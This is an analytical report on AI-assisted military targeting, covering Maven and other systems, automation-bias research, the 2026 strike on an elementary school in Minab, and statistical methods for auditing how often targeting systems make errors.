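Deciding how to treat the number of strikes is harder. Maven's purpose is to find more targets faster, so the software may have caused some of the additional strikes. If it did, adjusting for the number of strikes would hide part of the harm it caused. But presidents have also raised and lowered the number for other reasons. According to figures quoted by Common Dreams, which are not the same as Airwars' count of alleged strikes, the United States carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 and only 51 during President Biden's four years in office, while Maven was spreading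 through the armed forces. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports at least 104 strikes in 2026 by December 1.

The most serious problem is that troops did not necessarily begin relying on the software when it arrived. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". With help from a contractor, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. In one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. Because of this delay, some of the 153 strikes "after Maven" probably did not use it.

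If the software assisted 30 of those strikes and halved the share that harmed civilians, from 20% to 10%, the share for all 153 would fall only from 20% to 18%. If the software doubled the risk instead, the overall share would rise to 24%. Either change would be very hard to detect among so few strikes, so Maven could have made strikes safer or more dangerous without the study detecting it. The study's finding of no evidence that AI reduced harm is correct, but the headline could lead readers to think that AI caused the increase.

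Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, according to Bot Mutiny. A proper test of that claim would compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same area. The military may not have the records to make that comparison.

In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI's role, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it to choose the target, then said the command had "no way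 of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says they do not cover the technology used to choose targets.

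## Can human review stop a mistaken strike?

A human reviewer can stop a mistaken strike only if the reviewer has information that the targeting system did not use, time to examine it, and the authority to refuse. Armed forces often respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will decide. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said during the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. On the first day of that war, the United States hit an elementary school that people had approved as a target.

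Suppose a list of 1,000 buildings includes 20 that are really civilian. A reviewer who reads only the file that put each building on the list has no way to find them. Recent photographs would expose 15 of the 20, but if the reviewer has time to examine only 400 of the 1,000 buildings, we would expect six of the mistakes to come to light. If a commander then overrules half the objections, the review saves three buildings and the other 17 stay on the list. In general:

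mistakes stopped = mistakes on the list × share the information would expose × share of targets examined × share of objections upheld

This assumes that reviewers believe what they see. Someone can have the right photograph and still defer to the machine.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

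The study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet classified ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests. They randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

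Horowitz and Kahn had given the same test to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Those participants changed their answers more often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and those who knew only a little about AI were especially prone to trust it too much. The new study compared the cadets with the 702 participants from the 2022 group who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

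| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as an estimated share of trials with wrong AI advice | 8% | 18% |
| Switched when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still undergoing tests | 4.6% | 11.4% |

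The cadets' rate of automation bias was less than half the public's, at 3.9% compared with 9.0%. Both rates include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. The estimates of 8% for cadets and 18% for the public are more useful for judging a reviewer, because they show how often wrong advice changed someone's answer. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and trust in AI.

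The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that distrust was more common than excessive trust. That conclusion is doubtful because the count apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Only about half the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice.

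Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain why the cadets did better, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and were volunteers who received a small course credit. They were also much better at recognizing the aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

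### What the airplane task leaves out

The study measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where the correct answer was visible in the picture. A targeting officer may have a clear picture of a building but no way to see who uses it.

The participants also committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas an officer using Maven may see the machine's suggestion first and look for reasons to accept it. None of the participants had a commander waiting for a decision.

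Wrong advice was common in the test, which gave people a reason to stay alert, but it may be rare in practice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after the adviser had spoken.

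### The pace of the Iran war

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). On the first day, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds.

If a proper check takes an hour, 340 targets a day require 34 reviewers working ten-hour shifts, and 1,000 require 100. The American military could easily find that many people. Careful review is possible at this pace, but only if commanders assign enough qualified staff to it.

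The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to look for civilians, from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept (2026). One person working a ten-hour day would have had less than two minutes for each of 340 targets. Even the full team would have had about 18 minutes for each, so it would have needed to start before the war or concentrate on doubtful cases.

Much of the work could be done in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that fixed sites go onto target lists years before a war and that reviewers normally look at them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. But by March 11 they had together hit about 8,900 targets, so even 9,000 hours would average about an hour per target, including the time needed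 to find it.

Software can give reviewers more time if it takes over routine work. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Some of that saving presumably comes from no longer copying data between programs. Commanders can use the saved time to check targets or to strike more of them.

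Haste has contributed to mistakes even without AI. Investigators partly blamed the botched 2021 Kabul strike on having only several hours to gather intelligence, according to *DoD Says Botched Afghanistan Airstrike in Final Days of War* (2021). In Gaza, an Israeli officer described reviews that took about 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

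### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, parents in the southern Iranian town of Minab were collecting their children from Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school because the bombing of Iran had begun. Abdollah Karyanipak was waiting at the door for his sons, aged seven and eight, when a missile hit the building and killed both boys. "I went back toward the school entrance, but it wasn't there anymore," he told the Washington Post.

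Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation published that September. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but the Post found from satellite images that it had been walled off since 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

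An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the playground and painted walls had appeared. Reviewers may therefore have had a picture of a school and no reason to question its label.

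The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each site has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the school's record was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

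Accounts differ on how the school was labeled in the record, but any of the reported labels would have been wrong. Most say it was listed as a naval facility. One of the Post's sources said officials had identified the building as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area.

Commanders did receive a more general warning. Critical databases carried notices that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior officers bypassed the notices for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the notices were part of the platform used to develop targets and called for staff to verify old intelligence again.

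If such a notice appears on most records, it provides little information about any one of them, which may be why officers felt able to ignore it. But checking the marked targets need not have taken long. Suppose half of the 1,000 first-day targets carried a notice and each needed two hours of checking. Fifty analysts working ten-hour days would finish in two days. A delay of that length can matter when the target is a missile launcher that may move or fire, but a building would have stayed in place.

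Targeting staff could also have requested target vetting, a formal check of the underlying intelligence that is optional under American doctrine. It is unclear whether anyone did. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Reported death tolls vary:

| Account | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
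| Bloomberg, as summarized by Erfan | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| The Decoder | not given | about 120 |
| NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2026) | at least 165 | "many" |
| Klare | more than 170 | most of the dead |
| Iranian state media, in the Washington Post | at least 175 | "many" |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The number 168 also circulated in Iran as the total for all victims, so the highest figure may come from a misunderstanding.

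### An old label as a proxy

The strike on the school also involved a proxy, though not anyone's travel or phone calls. The military relied on a record of how people had used the building years earlier, although the relevant fact was how they were using it in February 2026.

A record like this becomes less reliable with age. Suppose that 1% of military sites change to civilian use each year and nobody updates the records. A list of 1,000 such sites would include about 96 civilian ones after 10 years and about 182 after 20. Nobody has published the real rate of change for Iran, but American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times report.

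Independent evidence could have corrected this error, and some was easy to get. Albergotti reports that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Repeated reviews of the same record can't correct this kind of error, and neither can precise weapons.

### Did AI contribute?

American officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which they attributed to human error. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to add public information about the school to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can examine far more images and documents than people can.

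In Bloomberg's September account, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review described several failures that compounded one another. The intelligence was outdated, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. After an order in late February for an extensive assault, staff had much less time to finalize targets than in earlier wars, and they relied too heavily on Maven.

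Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it didn't. If they took the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, a kind of error the West Point test could not measure.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, although it has since added a feature to look for such problems. Palantir may be right about what Maven was designed to do, but it would still be dangerous that some users misunderstood what the software did.

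The March and September accounts are easier to reconcile than Erfan's headline suggests. The record was wrong for years before the war, so Maven almost certainly did not create the original error. But it could have contributed by helping a small staff assemble so many targets so quickly, or by leading them to believe, wrongly, that something was checking the records. The September account deserves more weight on these points because its sources took part in the review, while the March sources spoke before investigators had finished. All the sources were anonymous, and officials may prefer blaming software or old data to blaming commanders.

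It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested and ranked targets for the campaign and supplied their coordinates. Klare cites a preliminary assessment that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. A former senior defense official told the Post that the site had probably been on an American target list long before. The school could have been on both lists if Maven drew on the older one.

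Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the strike is plausible too. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images, and software could have searched for schools near every target. But someone has to order these checks and act on the results. Reviewers would normally request an image comparison only after noticing something odd, and the outdated information gave them little reason to be suspicious.

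The legal dispute is mainly about what the military should have checked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The public evidence supports that view, since the 2019 note and the business listings show that better information was easy to get. UN investigators have since concluded that the strike was probably a war crime, according to Erfan.

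### The unreleased report

President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible. But within a week, the military's first two damage assessments indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen. A third stage, in which DIA analysts would normally examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. One official said the separate investigation announced in March was meant to replace it, but other sources said both could have happened at the same time.

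An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. The command kept them for further examination because, an official said, the failures went back years and involved many layers of the organization. In July Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake was "possible", but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings (Associated Press, 2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report on the strike until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). The report had been almost finished for months, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).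 After the elections, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing and had not formally accepted responsibility.

Cooper told senators in May that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in the war, according to The Intercept. That figure is not a credible measure of how many strikes harmed civilians. Even at the American-led coalition's official rate in Iraq, one in 157 airstrikes, about 80 of 13,000 strikes would have harmed civilians.

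Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, but Central Command restricted the results to a handful of officers. Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes.

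## How could an audit measure the error rate of a target recognition system?

Auditors could randomly sample the people or objects that the system flagged, those it didn't flag, and those the armed force struck. Checkers who can't see the system's classifications would then use separate evidence to work out which were lawful targets. Medical researchers test screening tools in much the same way. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of heart disease in children, every child flagged by a quick scan received a full scan, as did a random sample of the others. At least two members of an expert panel read each full scan blind, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

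Target recognition is harder to audit because no scan can detect whether someone belongs to an armed group, and a strike destroys much of the evidence. Some of the audit therefore has to happen before anyone uses the system.

### Decisions to make in advance

An auditor first needs a written definition of the target category, dated before the system flags its first target. The U.S. drone campaigns had no public definition. After the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States counted military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, an official partly confirmed it, saying that if such men were in a home where people were known to be building explosives, "it's assumed that all of them are in on that effort". According to ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths*, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee was not aware of any change in how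 officials counted bodies. Without a dated rule, an auditor can't tell when the assumption began or which strikes it covered.

The definition also has to settle borderline cases, such as the police officers and unpaid helpers who made Lavender's error rate hard to interpret. A precise definition can still be unlawful, so an audit can't resolve a dispute like the one over the boat strikes.

For each decision, the software should save the features it used, the score, the threshold, the software version and the name of the person who approved the result. Without such records, Central Command could not say whether computer vision had helped select the target of the 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq. The records should also include the person's reasons for approving the result. In Gaza, Abraham reported, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices, so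 their approval is little evidence that the intelligence was sound.

Each piece of evidence also needs a date. The coordinates for the Minab school strike came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary finding reported by The New York Times. Dates would let an auditor measure how quickly the error rate rises as evidence ages.

Recording stated confidence also lets auditors compare it with results. According to The Intercept, the 2012 request to kill Qari Munib, the alleged Taliban subcommander, marked confidence between nine and ten on a scale from one to ten. After the strike, the dead man's identity was still "pending". One case proves little, but if an auditor had a few hundred such forms and found that strikes marked above nine had killed the right man only 70% of the time, commanders would know how far to trust the scale.

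Checkers also need to be allowed to answer "unknown". In *Who Is the Regression About?*, the economist Ayman Farahat (2026) required this in an audit of a language model that had labeled 35,618 job postings as remote or not remote. Readers marked a posting "undetermined" if the text did not settle the question, and the final results covered both possibilities. If checkers of 300 flags find 210 right, 30 wrong and 60 unknown, the error rate is between 10% and 30%, depending on how many of the unknowns are wrong, a range that the CIA's label "other militants" did not allow for.

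Finally, the auditors should choose the denominators before they see any results. In the table's invented example, a system flags 1,000 people and an armed force then carries out 200 strikes, each aimed at one of the flagged people.

| What the auditors count | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who were not lawful targets | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Strikes aimed at someone who was not a lawful target | 30 of 200 | 15% |
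| Strikes that killed at least one civilian | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| Civilians among the dead | 230 of 500 | 46% |

All four rates are correct, and an agency free to choose afterwards which to report could publish only the first. The 70% success rate on the Operation Haymaker slides likewise counted missions and left out most of the dead. According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, American operators also called a strike or raid that neutralized a target's phone a "touchdown". A touchdown rate would count a strike as a success even if the target had lent the phone to someone else.

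Consistent denominators also make comparisons possible. Larry Lewis, a civilian-harm researcher who studied American operations in Afghanistan, partly with classified data, told The Intercept that drone strikes there were ten times as likely to kill civilians as strikes by conventional aircraft, even though "we assume that they're surgical."

### Drawing the sample

Auditors need a random sample of flagged people to estimate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are valid targets. They need a separate sample of strikes to estimate how often strikes hit the wrong people, because commanders don't attack flagged people at random. Commanders may attack those who are easiest to find, and civilians could make up a larger share of that group than of the whole list. A strike can also hit someone who was never on the list.

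An audit can easily overlook the people whom the system didn't flag, because nobody complains about a missing flag. In Farahat's audit, about 95% of the postings that the model labeled "remote" were remote. Checking only those postings would have made the model look excellent, even though it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The model caught postings that announced remote work near the top and tended to miss those that mentioned it once in a long description, which were often for better-paid jobs.

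Wrongly flagging someone matters more in targeting than in a study of wages, because it can kill a civilian. But commanders also need to know how many of the people just below the threshold are civilians. If checkers had already sampled that group, the Israeli army could have estimated how many civilians it would add to the list each time officers lowered Lavender's threshold.

Checkers should receive the flagged and unflagged cases shuffled together, with the scores removed, because seeing the system's output could bias their judgments. Farahat found that when a reader could see the salary in a job posting, the reader's judgments about remote work tracked pay about three times as steeply as in a blind reading. Farahat calls the difference suggestive but not conclusive.

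Blind checking is difficult at a bomb site because everyone knows which house the missile hit. Interviewers could ask about every household on a street without knowing which one the system had flagged, and a separate panel could then judge each household from a file that doesn't mention the strike or the score. Asking about the whole street would also avoid revealing to neighbors whom the military suspects.

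The panel's evidence must come from sources the system did not use. If software flagged a man because of his phone records, the panel could check his employment, neighbors' testimony or membership lists captured from the armed group. A panel that accepted the original signature as proof, as American officials did after the Datta Khel strike, would repeat the first judgment.

### Verification bias

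Verification bias occurs when people check only some cases and the system's output affects which ones they check. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy mainly to men whose blood test result is above a set level, so they have little information about cancer in men below it, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 older medical studies in major journals.

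In the invented district of 100,000 adults, the classifier flags 450 of the 500 fighters and 995 of the 99,500 civilians. If auditors check everyone flagged and a random tenth of everyone else, they would expect to find five of the 50 missed fighters and about 9,850 civilians in that tenth.

| | Truth | Checked cases pooled | Checked cases weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters flagged | 90% | 99% (450 of 455) | 90% (450 of 500) |
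| Share of civilians flagged | 1% | 9% (995 of about 10,850) | 1% (995 of about 99,500) |

Pooling the checked cases without weighting them overstates both the share of fighters the classifier finds and the share of civilians it wrongly flags. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same two distortions in medicine. The auditors can correct both because they chose the tenth of unflagged people they checked at random. Each of those people represents ten, so the auditors multiply the unflagged counts by ten.

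Using a different check for each group can also cause bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them received the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. An army would make a similar mistake if it investigated flagged people thoroughly and assumed that everyone else was a civilian because it had received no reports about them. The NSA made that assumption about the users of its randomly selected phones when it tested SKYNET.

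American investigators mainly examined strikes that someone had complained about, so their cases could have a higher rate of civilian harm than strikes in general. Auditors can avoid this bias by selecting strikes at random from the military's logs or by visiting every bombed site in a chosen area, as two reporters did in northern Iraq.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for a sample that was not random. Arifin and Yusof (2025) develop two methods for this in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. Such corrections assume that recorded facts, such as a patient's test result and age, account for which patients were checked. That assumption is hard to defend for airstrikes, because a remote village may be both difficult to visit and poorly understood by the analysts who targeted it, and the database may record neither fact.

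### How many cases to check

If checkers find no errors in a random sample of *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which leaves room for many errors when the sample is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use it for side effects that nobody suffered during a trial.

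If checkers examine 300 randomly chosen flags and find no errors, they can put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate with about 95% confidence. If 1% of flags were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make that even less likely. On a list of 10,000 people, a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong names. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, checkers would need to examine about 3,000 flags without finding an error.

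When auditors find errors, they should report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true error rate in 95% of repeated samples. Thirty errors in 300 cases gives an estimate of 10%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 14%. On a list of 10,000 people, that is about 700 to 1,400 errors. Checking 1,200 cases would narrow the interval to about 8% to 12%, since quadrupling the sample roughly halves the interval's width. The size of the list hardly affects the width unless the sample is a large part of the list.

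The interval accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. It is meaningless if an agency picks the 300 best-documented cases, and it doesn't allow for mistakes by the checkers. A larger number of bad labels can't replace good checks either. When Farahat estimated the pay gap for remote work from the language model's labels, the 95% interval missed the true value in all 200 trials at full sample size, because the large sample had narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

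An audit that counts deaths has to allow for correlated errors among people killed in the same strike. If analysts mistake a family for fighters, every death in the house results from the same error. Suppose auditors check 300 deaths from 30 strikes, with ten deaths in each and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors within a strike. The sample then contains about as much information as 55 independent deaths, and an observed error rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 21%. Investigating more strikes would narrow that interval more than identifying more bodies from the same strikes.

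A good overall result can also hide how little the auditors have learned about a particular group. If all 300 flags they checked were right but only ten belonged to people living along a smuggling road, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 26%. Ordinary travel may be especially likely to look suspicious there, so auditors should check more cases from that group and give each one less weight in the overall estimate.

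Rare misses take the most work to measure. If the auditors in the invented district checked one in 100 unflagged people, or about 986, they would expect to find half a fighter and would most likely find none. If they found none, the rule of three says there could be up to 300 fighters among the 98,555 unflagged people, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 40%. The prostate paper found that statistical corrections work badly when a study contains few missed cases, as this audit would.

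Checking more people just below the threshold makes misses easier to find, but most of the uncertainty still comes from the rest of the population. In Farahat's audit, a single reading from the largest group could represent 300 postings. Auditors usually begin with a small pilot, then assign more checkers to groups that are large or where their findings vary most. For groups where the pilot found no errors, Farahat also has the auditors use the upper limit from the rule of three instead of assuming that the error rate is zero. Otherwise, they would stop checking the groups they knew least about.

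### Correcting for mistakes by the checkers

The checkers will sometimes take a civilian for a fighter or a fighter for a civilian. If auditors know how often each mistake happens, they can correct the result with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The share of people whom the checkers judge to be civilians has two parts:

measured share = (true share × share of civilians recognized) + ((1 − true share) × share of fighters wrongly cleared)

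Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share − share of fighters wrongly cleared) ÷ (share of civilians recognized − share of fighters wrongly cleared)

Suppose the checkers judge that 10% of flagged people are civilians. If they recognize 80% of civilians and mistake 5% of fighters for civilians, the true share of civilians is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 7%. If they recognize only 40% of civilians and mistake 1% of fighters for civilians, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.40 − 0.01), or about 23%. On a list of 10,000 people, the same measured rate could therefore mean about 670 civilians or about 2,300.

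The second case is closer to the American rule for counting the dead, under which checkers rarely mistake a fighter for a civilian but count many civilians as fighters. Correcting for these errors then raises the estimated civilian share.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to rapid HIV tests in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated infection rate to 2.4%.

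But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to a rate of nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 uninfected people. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the formula would have given a rate of about minus 1%.

A negative estimate means that the accuracy assumed for the check doesn't fit the data, either by chance or because the check performs differently in the new setting. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the formula often gives negative results and that users treat a test's accuracy as certain when it is only an estimate. The formula can't correct an audit if no one has tested the checkers' accuracy.

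Auditors have to test the checkers on people whose status is already clear, such as prisoners who have admitted fighting or hospital staff whom colleagues can vouch for. These people are likely to be easier to classify than the average person on a target list, so the test would give an accuracy that is too high for the list as a whole. Auditors should therefore recalculate the system's error rate with several lower values for the checkers' accuracy to see how much it changes.

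### When no perfect check exists

For many people on a target list, no available source is reliable enough to serve as ground truth. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in software that advises doctors, courts and welfare agencies. Such software usually predicts a proxy label that is easy to record. One medical system, for example, predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their medical need, which led to racial disparities in access to care.

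The Hui–Walter framework estimates the accuracy of two imperfect checks from how often they agree and disagree. Auditors apply both checks in two populations with different shares of fighters, such as a garrison town and a market town. Each population yields three independent figures: the shares of people classified as fighters by both checks, by only the first and by only the second. Auditors can use the resulting six figures to solve for six unknowns: the two error rates of each check and the share of fighters in each town.

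The calculation depends on the strong assumptions that each check is equally accurate in both towns and that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same informant, they will agree when the informant lies, and the calculation will count their agreement as accuracy. In the early years of the Afghan war, a business rival falsely told the Americans that Haji Matin, a timber trader in the Korengal Valley, was a militant, according to The Intercept. If two agencies had each heard the rival's story, each could have taken the other's report as confirmation.

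American forces bombed Matin's house, killing several members of his family, and then turned one of his lumberyards into an outpost. He became a powerful insurgent leader. By 2012 his picture was on a military chart of Munib's associates, so an auditor who treated that chart as the truth would have scored the original accusation as correct. Guerdan and colleagues call such outcomes decision-dependent, because the decision can change the outcome that people later use to judge it. An auditor of targeting decisions can avoid this problem by asking what the person was doing when the attackers made their decision and excluding later events.

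Auditors can also compare the system's classifications with several proxies for being a fighter. If a system trained on a watchlist has learned to recognize fighters, its classifications should also agree with membership records and local testimony. If they match only the watchlist, the system has probably learned the habits of the analysts who compiled it. This comparison can reveal a bad proxy with little effort, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

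The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier research on child welfare, requires even less work. Designers imagine that the software predicts its proxy label perfectly and list the problems that remain. If SKYNET had perfectly predicted which phones the NSA was already watching, it would still have flagged people the agency was watching by mistake and missed every courier the agency had never noticed.

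### Testing again when conditions change

An error rate describes one version of a system at one threshold, in one place and period. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that performed well under ideal conditions. After a small change in the sensor data, it was right only about 25% of the time while it reported 90% confidence. Users could not have relied on low confidence scores to detect the failure.

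Less visible changes matter too. Most of the fighters may leave a town, which lowers the base rate, or they may learn to leave their phones at home.

Auditors therefore need to test the system again before it is used in a new region or with a new sensor, and after any change to the software, the threshold or the definition of a target. They also need to retest it after an event that changes how civilians live, such as a mass evacuation. By that standard, the reported check of Lavender early in the war was not enough, because officers kept changing the threshold afterwards.

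Auditors should also sample continuously, because some changes go unnoticed. For a system with a 10% error rate, they could check 50 random flags a week and investigate whenever they find 11 or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about one week in 100. If the true rate jumped to 25%, the auditors would have a 74% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two. The checks would have to be quick, because an investigation that takes months, as many American ones did, would come too late to stop the strikes.

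### Evidence that a strike destroys

After a missile strike, investigators can't question the person killed, and the people who knew that person best may have died in the same house. After a raid, it is often easier to check whether the system identified the target correctly, because soldiers can question prisoners. Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar gap in the courts, where researchers can observe whether defendants commit new offenses only if a judge releases them. If auditors scored a targeting system mainly on prisoners, they would learn how well it works where soldiers can reach people, but much less about how well it works where the military relies on missiles.

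An armed force can avoid part of this problem by checking flags before anyone acts on them. It would run the software for a trial period without striking the people it flagged, while checkers investigated a random sample of them. According to Abraham, the Israeli army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool before it approved the list, so it had an opportunity to run such a trial. A trial before a war can expose a system that is already unreliable, though it can't establish how the system will perform during the war.

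Auditors won't be able to visit some sites because of fighting or because local authorities refuse entry. They should keep those cases in the sample as unknowns. Replacing them with sites that are easier to visit would make the result look more complete, but it would describe only accessible places. Satellite images and telephone interviews can resolve some of the unknowns, though the interviews reach only people who survived and have a working phone.

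The intelligence that auditors check against may also share the system's errors. An auditor who checked the strike on the Minab school against the military's own target database would have counted it as correct. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that software will cross-check targets against public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. That could catch a school or clinic wrongly listed as a target. But no public map records who belongs to an armed group, so auditors checking whether a person was correctly targeted would still depend on witnesses, captured documents and intelligence files, any of which may repeat the accusation that put the person on the list.

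## Who is able to audit these systems, and what do the rules require?

None of the main rules on military AI requires an armed force to measure how often a targeting system makes errors once it is in use. The rules mostly call for checks before a weapon enters service, or for a human decision before it fires. Several official bodies could audit these systems, but the United States has weakened some of those bodies since 2025.

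### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a reviewer might reject a rocket that nobody can aim. The article sets no maximum error rate, and states don't have to publish their reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review new weapons.

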